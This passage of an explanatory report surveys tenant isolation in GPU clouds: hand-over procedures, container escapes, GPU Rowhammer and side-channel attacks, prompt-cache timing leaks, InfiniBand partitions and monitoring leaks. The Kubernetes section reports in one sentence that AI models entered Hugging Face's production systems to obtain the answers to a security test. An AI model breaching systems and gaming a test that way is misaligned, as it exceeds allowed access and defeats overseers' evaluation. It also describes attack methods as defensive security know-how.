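RShim matters most because a tenant can use it to install a complete operating system on the card, which NVIDIA documents as a normal way to set up a DPU. A malicious tenant could change the software that enforces network isolation, and the change would survive a reinstall of the server. Nanos and colleagues found the link open on at least one host in early checks of a handful of providers, but these checks don't show how common the mistake is.

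### Leftover GPU memory

Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a GPU's memory isn't properly cleared after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the data left in it.

Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated a related leak, LeftoverLocals, in January 2024. Their program read data that another program had left in local memory, a small, fast working area on the GPU chip. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, it recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or about 181 megabytes for one query to a language model with 7 billion weights. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

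The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it on the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm chips they tested. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some products. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs, but an administrator has to switch it on.

LeftoverLocals shows that a GPU will not necessarily clear its memory by itself. It involved two programs using the same GPU in quick succession, so it is weak evidence about a server that has been switched off between tenants. A bare-metal operator cannot rely on the GPU's driver to clear the memory either, because the next tenant can install a different one. The operator has to clear the memory before handing over the server.

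### Hardware roots of trust and measured boot

A hardware root of trust is a component that software cannot alter, where checks on everything else begin. Guo and Tomlinson recommend it as a defence against firmware attacks. Secure boot uses it to block code without a valid signature, while measured boot records which code ran.

During a measured boot, each stage calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the next stage before starting it. A security chip called a TPM (Trusted Platform Module) combines this with the value it already holds:

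new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next stage)

Malicious software can add to this record but cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the server. To check the server, the operator sends the TPM a random number. The TPM returns the number and the record's final value, signed with a key that stays inside the chip. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old answer. The operator then compares the final value with the one from a server known to be clean. Attestation of running workloads uses the same principle.

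A match shows that the expected code started, but that code may still have flaws. The server's TPM also does not usually measure the software on the BMC or DPU, so those need their own roots of trust, which can be incomplete. On one Supermicro motherboard, Ivanov found that the root of trust checked only the BMC's bootloader, the program that starts its operating system, so his altered operating system still ran.

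### The hand-over

Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centers lack established security standards, so operators have to work out much of the hand-over procedure themselves. A thorough one would have six steps:

1. Revoke credentials. The operator disconnects the server from the old tenant's networks and storage, cancels the tenant's keys and passwords, and resets the BMC's accounts in case the tenant added one.
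2. Clear memory. The operator clears the server and GPU memory, then cuts all power, including the standby power that keeps the BMC running. A restart alone may leave data in place.
3. Erase the disks cryptographically. A self-encrypting drive stores everything in encrypted form, so destroying its internal key makes all the data unreadable at once. Drives without this feature need another secure erasure method or physical destruction.
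4. Reflash firmware. This covers the BMC, boot firmware, DPU, other network cards, GPUs and drives, together with their stored settings. Where possible, the operator should use a method that does not rely on the old firmware to replace itself. It then closes the internal channel to the BMC and puts the DPU in zero-trust mode.
5. Compare measurements with known-good values. The operator checks every component that can provide them and keeps a server with an unexpected result out of service.
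6. Admit the next tenant. The operator installs a fresh operating system, issues new credentials and connects the server to the new tenant's network.

The operator erases the disks while the old firmware is still running, so malicious firmware could interfere with the erasure. If the operator later finds signs of tampering, it should erase the disks again.

Tenants can verify only part of this:

| Step | What the old tenant can check | What the new tenant can check |
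|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Whether its own logins still work | Usually nothing about BMC accounts |
| Clear memory | Only the operator's records | Whether readable data remains, though finding none proves little |
| Erase disks | Only the operator's records | Whether readable data remains on the disks it can access |
| Reflash firmware | Not applicable | Some version numbers, which malicious firmware can fake; whether the DPU is in zero-trust mode and RShim is absent |
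| Compare measurements | Not applicable | Signed TPM values, if the operator provides access and publishes known-good values |
| Admit the next tenant | Not applicable | Whether its new credentials and network settings are as agreed |

A DPU's mode is unusually easy to check. According to NVIDIA, an administrator can query it from the server, where "read only" indicates zero-trust mode. Other parts of the process are harder to check. Nanos and colleagues found that some GPU clouds reuse machines without rebuilding them. They offer a free tool that tenants can use to check for outdated software, but they interview operators and their customers to learn how operators manage firmware.

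The old tenant is in the weakest position because the operator clears its data after the tenant has lost access. The tenant can protect its disks by encrypting them with a key stored elsewhere and destroying that key when it leaves. It can also stop its jobs and overwrite the GPU memory before returning the server.

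## Several tenants on the same servers and GPUs

Renting each server to one tenant at a time can leave a lot of hardware idle, because a small inference service may need only part of a GPU. Many operators therefore run several tenants' workloads on one machine at once. They then have to isolate the tenants from each other while the workloads are running, which cleaning the machine between tenants does not do. Guo and Tomlinson expect attackers to target these shared systems more often as demand for AI grows.

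### From processes to dedicated servers

The main ways to separate workloads on a server differ in how much the tenants still share. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Boundary | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Its programs' memory, and files that permissions protect | Operating system, file system, network, GPU driver |
| Container | Its own view of files, network and running programs | Core of the operating system, GPU driver, the software that starts containers |
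| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | Hypervisor, processors, memory chips |
| Dedicated server | The whole machine | Networks, storage and management systems outside it |

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory and controls which files it can open. Containers add more separation, but they all send their requests to the same kernel. Linux accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a serious flaw in how it handles any of them could let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, which handles far fewer kinds of request.

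Hypervisors have flaws too. Guo and Tomlinson warn about breakouts from both containers and virtual machines. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to rely on virtual machines alone, though not as bad as relying on containers alone. Operators can combine the two by putting each tenant's containers inside a virtual machine, so that an attacker needs two separate flaws to break out.

GPUs weaken container isolation. A containerised program reaches an NVIDIA GPU through a large driver in the shared kernel, and the operator needs extra, highly privileged software to connect the container to the GPU.

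### NVIDIAScape

That extra software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. When a container starts, a helper program from the toolkit sets up the container's access to the GPU. The helper runs outside the container, with full administrator rights on the host, the machine that runs the containers.

In vulnerable versions, the helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files a container starts from. Many AI services let customers supply their own images, so a tenant could write those settings. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), the toolkit failed to restrict the settings before it started the helper. A malicious tenant could use them to run code with the helper's rights, take over the host and read every other tenant's data and models on it.

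The security company Wiz found the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, and reported it to NVIDIA at a hacking contest in May 2025. NVIDIA published a fix in July. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives it a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and notes that even a host that can't be reached from the internet is at risk, because the attack arrives inside the image.

Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit stops an image's settings from reaching the helper. Many clusters install the toolkit through another NVIDIA package, the GPU Operator. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version of that package, but Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected. Administrators should therefore check which version of the toolkit itself is running. Those who cannot update can switch off the vulnerable function.

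CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in July 2025, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Nanos and colleagues still found vulnerable GPU clouds in 2026, although on several a virtual machine separated the escaped container from the physical server.

Wiz had found similar problems in 2024, when its researchers ran their own code on AI services from Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP and could have reached other customers' models or data. They also disclosed an earlier escape flaw in the same NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. Wiz concludes that operators should never rely on containers alone to separate tenants and should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the repeated escapes support its advice.

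### Kubernetes with several tenants

The Kubernetes control plane is a group of programs that accept requests, store the cluster's settings and passwords, and decide which server runs each container. When tenants share a control plane, the operator usually gives each one a namespace, a section of the cluster with its own permissions. Namespaces are cheap and quick to set up. But a namespace mainly organises permissions, and one mistake in them can expose a tenant's jobs or passwords to its neighbours. Anyone who gains administrator rights over the control plane controls every tenant's workloads.

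Some products give each tenant what looks like a private control plane, but tenants whose containers run on the same servers still share a kernel. Giving each tenant its own control plane and servers avoids sharing either the control plane or the kernel. Nanos and colleagues list shared control planes among the common design mistakes at GPU clouds.

A default-deny network policy is important in a shared cluster. Kubernetes normally lets every container in a cluster connect to every other, so a tenant's database may be open to other tenants unless it requires a password. A default-deny policy blocks all connections except those explicitly allowed. It works only if the cluster's network software enforces it, and Kubernetes will accept the policy even if the software doesn't. Operators should therefore test it by trying to connect from one tenant to another.

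The other is an admission policy, which checks each new workload before the control plane accepts it. It can reject containers that ask for administrator rights on the host or access to the host's files. Without one, a user who is allowed to start containers can sometimes request one with no real isolation. According to company statements recounted by Nanos and colleagues, in July 2026 OpenAI's models entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a security test. The cluster involved had no such policy.

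Admission policies have limits as well. A rule against privileged containers would not have stopped NVIDIAScape, because the malicious image needed no special rights.

### Four ways to share a GPU

Tenants on one server may also share a GPU. The table again runs from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Processing cores | GPU memory | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Tenants take turns | One pool, which the driver divides | Memory chips, caches, usually the driver |
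| Software-defined virtual GPU | Usually take turns | A fixed amount for each virtual machine | Memory chips, caches, the host software that manages the GPU |
| Hardware partition (NVIDIA's MIG) | Separate cores | Separate memory channels and cache | Some control circuits, the link to the host, sometimes the driver |
| Whole-device assignment | All of them | All of it | The server's processors and memory, sometimes links between GPUs |

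With time-slicing, the GPU switches between tenants, and common scheduling tools give each one 250 milliseconds at a time. The driver stops one tenant's program from reading another's memory directly, but both tenants' data can be in the same chips at the same time. One tenant can also use up the memory or crash the GPU for everyone.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, gives each virtual machine what appears to be its own GPU. Each tenant runs its own copy of the driver, so a flaw in that copy does not immediately expose other tenants. Software on the host still divides up the physical GPU.

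MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) divides some data center GPUs into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores and route to memory. Whole-device assignment gives one tenant the entire GPU, usually through a virtual machine. The server's IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, should stop that GPU from reading memory that belongs to others.

An operator has to choose a boundary for both the server and the GPU, and the weaker one limits the protection. If the operator assigns MIG partitions to ordinary containers, a tenant who escapes their container can take over the host and with it every partition, even though the hardware partitioning works as designed.

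### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row many thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change their bits. An attacker can use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to alter data that their program has no permission to access. Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

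The attack produced eight bit flips across four memory banks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that some clouds also rent out. Each flip required reading a nearby row at least 12,300 times before the chip's regular refresh restored the charge.

Eight bit flips are enough to ruin a model. The team attacked image-recognition models whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Five of those bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. This error then spreads through the rest of the calculation. Average accuracy across five models fell from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent in the worst of 50 attempts on each model. The 50 attempts took about half an hour, but eight were usually enough.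 Flips in the less important bits of a weight made almost no difference.

The experiment assumed that the attacker and victim time-sliced the same GPU, that the victim used a memory manager that quickly reuses freed memory, and that error correction was off. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit, which was enough to stop this attack. MIG should also prevent the attack between tenants, because each partition uses separate memory channels, so the attacker's data cannot be next to the victim's in memory.

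In April 2026, three further attacks went beyond damaging models. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge target the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use (The Hacker News, 2026). By changing a page table, an attacker can read and write other programs' GPU memory. GPUBreach then used bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole host. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes GPUBreach's developers as saying they also extracted language-model weights and secret encryption keys from GPU memory. Google offered them a $600 reward, which heise online, in *GPUBreach*, took as a sign that the company did not consider the danger very serious.

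ECC blocked all of these attacks. In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that bypasses it. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to distract the memory's built-in defence. GPUThor concentrates far more of its reads on the rows next to the data it is trying to corrupt.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Defeats ECC? |
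|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined models' accuracy | No |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host even if the IOMMU is on | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Higher privileges if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host even if the IOMMU is on | Yes |

The number of flips matters because ECC on these cards can repair one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a different single error, so the GPU "repairs" a correct bit and continues with false data. When flips are rare, three almost never fall within the same 16 bytes.

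With ECC on, GPUThor produced 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not repair, and one triple error that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. An attacker could cause about one such crash an hour, which the team estimates would take a cloud server out of service for 5.5 hours a day. The triple error let the researchers take over the host. Finding a usable set of bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. Detected errors can also be exploited, because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off.

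The GPUThor team caused bit flips on four models of card with error correction (ECC) off, but demonstrated a takeover with ECC on only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works on all four. The team rented the other three models from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to switch ECC on. Other clouds let tenants switch it off. In both cases, the operator's settings determine how well a tenant's neighbours can protect themselves.

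The GPUs that train the largest models have so far resisted these attacks. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30. Both are data center cards with high-bandwidth memory, a different design from GDDR6. GPUThor also failed on several newer GDDR6 cards. These tests show only that the read patterns tried did not work on the cards tested. ECC looked like a sufficient defence until August. Lin and colleagues note that the A100 and its successors have error correction of about the same strength, so a triple error would get past it if somebody found a way to cause one.

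NVIDIA now advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, according to a notice from OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. NVIDIA also recommends using data center products where security matters most, reviewing GPU sharing, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the takeover of the host. GPUThor's results support that for detected errors, but the triple-error attack worked with the IOMMU on. Because the weakness is in the memory chips, a driver update alone cannot fully fix it.

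According to The Next Web, the researchers say more bluntly that tenants who do not trust each other should not share a physical GPU. They planned to publish their attack code on November 15. A tenant with its own GPU still has some reason to worry if it runs other people's code, such as downloaded models or software written by an AI agent.

### Side channels across hardware partitions

MIG protects well against the known Rowhammer attacks but does not completely hide one tenant's activity from another. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies two leaks between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module.

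The GPU in a GH200 can read the main processor's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. Hardware counters therefore record how often the GPU reads each region of main memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into GPU memory. The chip has a limited number of these counters, and all MIG partitions share them. When one tenant's work takes over a counter that another tenant was using, the second tenant's data does not move when it should. A tenant can watch for these missed moves to learn about its neighbour's activity. The driver also leaks information, because it handles these moves for every tenant and responds more slowly when a neighbour keeps it busy.

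| Test across MIG partitions | Result |
|---|---|
| Two cooperating programs passing a message through the counters | 8,500 bits a second, with 1.5 percent errors |
| The same through delays in the driver | 8,100 bits a second, with 4 percent errors |
| Telling 10 GPU programs apart through the counters | 94 percent correct |
| Telling language models apart through delays | About 90 percent correct |
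| Estimating the length of a neighbour's prompt | Wrong by 4.6 tokens on average |

The two message tests need a cooperating program on each side, so they matter mostly when an intruder is trying to smuggle out data it has already reached. The other tests work against a neighbour that does not cooperate. They reveal which model the neighbour runs and how long its prompts are, but not the text of the prompts or the model's weights.

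NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and because customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, and many tenants would gain little from knowing that a neighbour runs a certain model. But operators sell MIG as hardware isolation, and the partition does not fully protect a tenant that wants to keep its activity secret.

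The attack relies on a feature of the GH200, and the researchers ran their tenants in containers that shared a driver. NVIDIA does not offer vGPU for the Arm processors in these modules, so tenants could not have had separate drivers. The driver leak might disappear in set-ups where each tenant has its own driver, but the counters are part of the hardware, so tenants would still share them.

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), by Zhang, Allen and colleagues, had already raised doubts about MIG by showing that partitions shared a cache the GPU uses to look up memory addresses. Information can also leak when each tenant has a whole GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between separate GPUs in the same server. Tenants avoid sharing host memory only if each has a dedicated server.

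### Prompt caches that answer too quickly

Customers of a hosted AI model usually share more than a GPU. The same running program often handles all their requests, so only the service's own code separates them.

Many services keep a prompt's key-value cache after answering it. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses the stored results and starts its answer sooner. When all customers share the cache, an attacker can test guesses about what others wrote by sending a prompt and measuring the time until the answer begins. A quick start suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

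Suppose the hospital that drafts discharge letters starts every prompt with the same instructions, followed by the patient's name. An attacker who knew the instructions could try one name after another. This is difficult in practice because the guess has to match from the first word, cached results may disappear within minutes, and some services cache only long prompts. Each guess also puts the attacker's own text into the cache, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating it. The attack works best against text that is mostly predictable, such as forms and templates.

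In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for caches shared between customers. They sent prompts from one account, then prompts with the same opening from another, and compared the second account's response times with those for new text. Eight services showed signs of caching, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache between unrelated customers. After the researchers told the companies, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or documenting their caching publicly.

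The researchers used only their own prompts, so the audit shows that the leak existed but not that anyone used it to spy on customers. They ran their tests in late 2024, so the results don't show how a particular service behaves now. *I Know What You Asked* (2025), a separate laboratory study, showed that an attacker could reconstruct a prompt piece by piece on a shared system.

The usual remedy is to give each tenant its own cache. A service can do this without separate hardware by adding a secret value, different for each tenant, to the label on each cached result. Two tenants who send identical text then get different labels, so neither reuses the other's results. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, offers this option. Operators have to decide how narrowly to define a tenant. A cache shared by a whole hospital would still let an employee in one department test guesses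 about another department's patients.

Separate caches also limit damage from bit flips. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines the effects of such errors in cache blocks that several users share. It notes that GPUs with GDDR memory commonly have error correction (ECC) switched off by default. One wrong value in the cached data for a shared prompt opening could affect the answers to everyone whose prompt starts with that text.

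### Adapters and vector stores

Many services fine-tune a model for each customer without copying the whole model. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and keep one shared copy of the original model in GPU memory. For each request, the service applies the adapter of the customer who sent it.

Sharing one model among several tenants' adapters saves a great deal of memory, but the service must choose the adapter based on who has logged in. If it relies on an adapter name in the request, a customer could ask for another customer's adapter and query it about the data used to train it. The prompt cache must also keep separate entries for each adapter, because the same text produces different intermediate results with different adapters. A tenant whose adapter contains confidential knowledge may prefer its own copy of the model in its own virtual machine.

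Vector stores are databases of embeddings, often with the original text alongside. An operator can give each tenant its own database, or keep all documents in one and filter each search by tenant. The filter is cheaper, but a single query without it can return another company's documents, which the model may then quote in its answer. The service should add the filter itself after checking the user's login, and never leave this to the model, since a crafted prompt might cause the model to search beyond the tenant's own documents. Separate databases with separate encryption keys protect better against programming mistakes and make it easier to delete everything when a tenant leaves.

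### What stronger isolation costs

ECC is one of the few protections here whose overhead has been measured. In Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer tests on the A6000, ECC used about 6.5 percent of the memory, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12 percent and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent. That overhead is modest for a GPU shared by strangers, because ECC protects against every GPU Rowhammer attack before GPUThor. Many data center cards already have some error correction built into their memory chips.

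Most of the cost of stronger boundaries comes from idle hardware. A tenant in a MIG partition cannot use its neighbour's idle cores, as it could with time-slicing. Giving each tenant a whole GPU can cost far more. If five services each use a fifth of a GPU on average, they might fit on one card as long as their busy periods do not coincide. Giving each service its own card would take five times as much hardware and leave 80 percent of it idle. Dedicated servers waste almost no capacity when a training job keeps them busy.

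Separate prompt caches probably cost less than separate GPUs, because most repeated text comes from a single customer's instructions. Separate caches slow the service mainly when unrelated customers send the same long text, such as the standard instructions of a popular application.

An operator can reduce the waste by letting people who already trust each other share hardware more freely. For example, test jobs from one research team can reasonably time-slice a GPU inside that team's own virtual machine. When unrelated customers can run their own code, the Rowhammer results are a reason to give each customer a whole GPU, and the container escapes are a reason to put each customer in a separate virtual machine.

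## Shared networks, storage and monitoring in GPU clouds

In a GPU cloud, even tenants with their own servers share the operator's switches for traffic, its storage for checkpoints, and its monitoring system for performance figures. A mistake in any of these shared systems can expose one tenant to another, even if nobody breaks out of a server.

Much of the public evidence about such mistakes comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for the firm's ClusterMAX ratings and ran lighter checks on other providers. They tested from the customer's side and interviewed operators and their customers about the parts a tenant cannot see. They looked only for faults that were already public, some of them for more than three years.

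### The front network and the fabric

A GPU cluster's front network connects it to storage and the outside world over ordinary links. Its back network, or fabric, connects its servers to each other over fast links. During training, each GPU calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the GPUs must combine these corrections before the next step, so a slow link can hold up the whole job.

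The fabric relies on RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card write data straight into another server's memory, including GPU memory, with little work for the processor. The two common types of fabric are InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, and RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet.

In an account of how it secured InfiniBand in its cloud, Oracle counts a third network, made up of very fast links, such as NVLink, between GPUs in one server or a few neighbouring ones. NVIDIA told the PAGE404 researchers that customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. However, NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, from the manual for its cloud management software NICo, says that one NVLink network can hold partitions belonging to different tenants. GPUs can communicate only within their own partition.

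### Why inspection and encryption are hard

A firewall on the front network can inspect packets before forwarding them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that GPU fabrics have no equivalent inspection points. The report covers single-tenant data centers, but a shared fabric has the same problem.

Inspecting packets on GPU networks is difficult partly because it adds delay. Oracle says each InfiniBand switch adds about 500 nanoseconds, so a device that took 10 microseconds to inspect a packet would add as much delay as 20 switches. The volume of traffic is also an obstacle, since a server with eight GPUs may have a 400-gigabit link for each, or 3.2 terabits a second in total. RDMA also bypasses the operating system, so ordinary firewall software on the server cannot inspect the traffic.

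Encryption has to keep up with the same speeds. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* lists MACsec, which encrypts the link between two neighbouring Ethernet devices, among its network security requirements. MACsec protects against cable tapping, but each switch decrypts the traffic before forwarding it, so MACsec does not help if a switch sends one tenant's data to another.

Encrypting data end to end between servers would help, but it would conflict with NVIDIA's SHARP, a feature that speeds up training by having network switches combine results from many GPUs. A switch cannot normally do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Operators therefore depend mainly on rules about which servers may communicate.

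### Virtual networks on Ethernet

Operators of Ethernet networks usually give each tenant a virtual network. A VLAN adds a 12-bit network number to each packet, which allows about 4,000 separate networks. VXLAN wraps the packet inside another one and uses a 24-bit number, which allows about 16 million. The tenant should see only its virtual network and have no access to the physical network underneath.

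In NVIDIA's design, the DPU in each server keeps a separate routing table for every tenant network, and other rules block tenants from the management networks. This isolation works only if the tenant cannot take control of the DPU.

Oracle's RoCE fabric also requires a server to authenticate itself before it gets any access. The operator's systems then configure the server's switch port for the right tenant. The switch enforces the boundary between tenants, so a tenant with full administrator rights on the server cannot remove it.

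Nanos and colleagues found front-end networks with no VLANs or VXLANs. They call relying on firewalls alone a common design mistake, because one wrong rule can then expose a tenant.

### How a default partition exposes tenants

On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager discovers and configures the devices on the fabric. It can divide the fabric into partitions, which work much like VLANs. Every ordinary data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. The first bit is 1 for full membership and 0 for limited membership, and the other 15 bits identify the partition.

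According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, two devices can communicate only if their 15-bit partition numbers match and at least one device is a full member. Two limited members of the same partition therefore cannot communicate.

Every fabric also has a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach all the devices. Its 15-bit number is all ones, so its key is 0xFFFF for full members and 0x7FFF for limited members.

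Suppose an operator puts tenant A's servers in partition 1 and tenant B's in partition 2, but leaves them all in the default partition as well. Whether A can reach B depends on the type of membership they have there:

| Connection | Tenants are full members of the default partition | Tenants are limited members of the default partition |
|---|---|---|
| Between two of A's servers | Allowed | Allowed through partition 1 |
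| From A's server to B's server | Allowed through the default partition | Blocked |
| From A's server to the subnet manager | Allowed | Allowed, because the subnet manager is a full member |

The first arrangement is the default. The manual for UFM, NVIDIA's software for managing these fabrics, says that all server ports join the default partition as full members unless the operator changes this. NVIDIA's practical guidelines say operators should make these ports limited members instead, and Oracle does so.

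Nanos and colleagues found this fault in a cluster where the provider had created a new partition for them but left the default one active. A standard diagnostic query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, including the names of other customers and of the provider's internal partitions. The auditors stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and to change the key that protects sensitive queries.

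They did not report reading anyone's data through this fault. An RDMA connection also needs a memory key, which the two sides exchange and the receiving network card checks. But a list of customers and their machines is itself confidential and would help an intruder choose a target.

On another provider's cluster, the auditors could see 80 nodes on the fabric, although they had rented only four. Their servers were full members of both their own partition and the default one. The same faulty partition settings also stopped their four servers from reaching each other in a basic connection test. The provider said it had not finished preparing the cluster for production and had rushed to hand it over. It also confirmed that one of its own keys gave access to every server without a password, so anyone who stole that key could have taken over the cluster.

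Correct partitions might not have hidden all 80 nodes, because partition checks do not apply to the messages that the subnet manager and some discovery tools use. Operators need other controls to stop a tenant from sending these messages.

### Management keys and tenants with full rights

InfiniBand has a separate set of keys for management. The main ones are:

| Key | What it protects |
|---|---|
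| M_Key | A device's fabric settings, which only the subnet manager should change |
| SM_Key | The role of subnet manager, so that an impostor cannot take over |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to the service that holds records about the fabric |
| VS_Key | Functions that NVIDIA's diagnostic tools use |
| AM_Key | Settings for SHARP calculations inside the switches |

These keys work like passwords. NVIDIA's security guide says that they play no part in encryption, while a 2026 NVIDIA blog post describes tenants on a shared fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated". The guide is more precise, because partition keys control where packets can go but do not encrypt them. Some settings let anyone read a device's configuration and require the M_Key only for changes.

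The subnet manager assigns partitions using each network card's hardware identifier, but Oracle found that a bare-metal tenant with full administrator rights could change that identifier. The tenant could then try to impersonate another tenant's server by copying its identifier. If the subnet manager detected the duplicate, it would disable both cards, cutting off the other tenant as well.

Oracle maps the entire fabric. It records each network card's identifier in the factory and tells the subnet manager which card belongs at each switch port. If the wrong identifier appears at a port, the subnet manager disables only that port. Oracle also gives every device a different management key and changes the keys daily. Firmware on the tenant's network card blocks subnet management messages, and Oracle locks that setting before handing over the server.

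This is Oracle's own description, not an outside test, but it does show how much work a secure InfiniBand cloud takes. Oracle says it found little detailed public guidance and had to work closely with its hardware supplier and study the specifications.

NVIDIA acknowledges in its blog post that operators underuse InfiniBand's isolation features, and says this is because InfiniBand is less widely understood than Ethernet. UFM now offers ready-made security profiles. One turns on isolation between tenants, and a stricter one adds the management keys and limits how many requests a server can send. A separate check scores the fabric's security and suggests fixes.

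Operators also have to keep the settings correct as tenants come and go. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, NICo compares the fabric with its records every 60 seconds by default and corrects any differences. NICo keeps a returned server out of use until it confirms that the server has left the previous tenant's partition. It also raises an alert if servers are full members of the default partition, but the operator has to fix that in UFM.

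### Storage permissions and keys

A GPU cloud may offer several kinds of storage, each with its own access rules. Guo and Tomlinson describe local disks, block storage, file systems and object storage. Training data may pass through more than one of these, so correct access rules on the object store do not protect a copy on a shared file system.

Some file systems accept whatever user identity the requesting server sends. This is reasonable when the operator controls every server, but a bare-metal tenant can create any user it likes. The storage system therefore has to link each volume to the tenant's network or to a credential that the tenant cannot forge. Nanos and colleagues found storage servers that did not enforce volume permissions correctly, and set-ups that let customers reach the physical storage network beneath their virtual one.

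Encrypting each tenant's files with a different key can limit the damage from a permission error. If the storage service decrypts files automatically, the error can still give another tenant readable data, but if the tenant encrypts the files before sending them, the other tenant gets only unreadable data. The tenant then has to protect the key, because losing it means losing the checkpoints, and make it available whenever a job restarts.

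Checkpoints need protection against changes as well as theft. Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint could alter the model that the job loads after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strong controls on access and integrity. A digital signature on each checkpoint would let the job detect changes before loading the checkpoint.

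### Monitoring that separates tenants only on the screen

Monitoring systems usually have a database that collects measurements from all the servers and a dashboard that displays them. The operator can separate tenants in the database or only on the dashboard. If they are separated only on the dashboard, a tenant who gets past it can see everyone's data.

Nanos and colleagues saw another tenant's machine on their dashboard alongside their own four. The provider corrected the display, but the auditors then found that the dashboard used a credential that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. When they queried the database directly, they found records from AI research institutions, banks, telecoms companies and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing.

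The records included GPU use, storage use by directory, project names and the number of requests to inference services. They also included firewall and switch measurements, the customers of GPU resellers, and the location of some tenants' administration servers. The auditors do not report finding prompts or model weights. But a competitor could have learned when a company was training a model or how busy its AI service was, and an attacker could have used the records to look for poorly protected servers.

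The provider fixed the fault within a week, and the auditors checked the repair. The general remedy is to give each tenant a credential that the database itself limits to that tenant's records, or to run a separate database for each tenant. Operators also need to restrict what their own staff can see. Nanos and colleagues list among the common design mistakes monitoring systems that let employees see tenants' logs without permission.

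### From a shared control plane to another tenant's workload

The audit's most serious finding combined several ordinary faults. One provider used the open-source version of vCluster, software that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane. The tenants' containers still ran on the same servers, and parts of the underlying control plane were shared too. The auditors could see other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines, so they investigated further and found that:

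- all the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date;
- the network policy that should have blocked connections between tenants did not work properly;
- the program that starts containers on each server was reachable from the internet.

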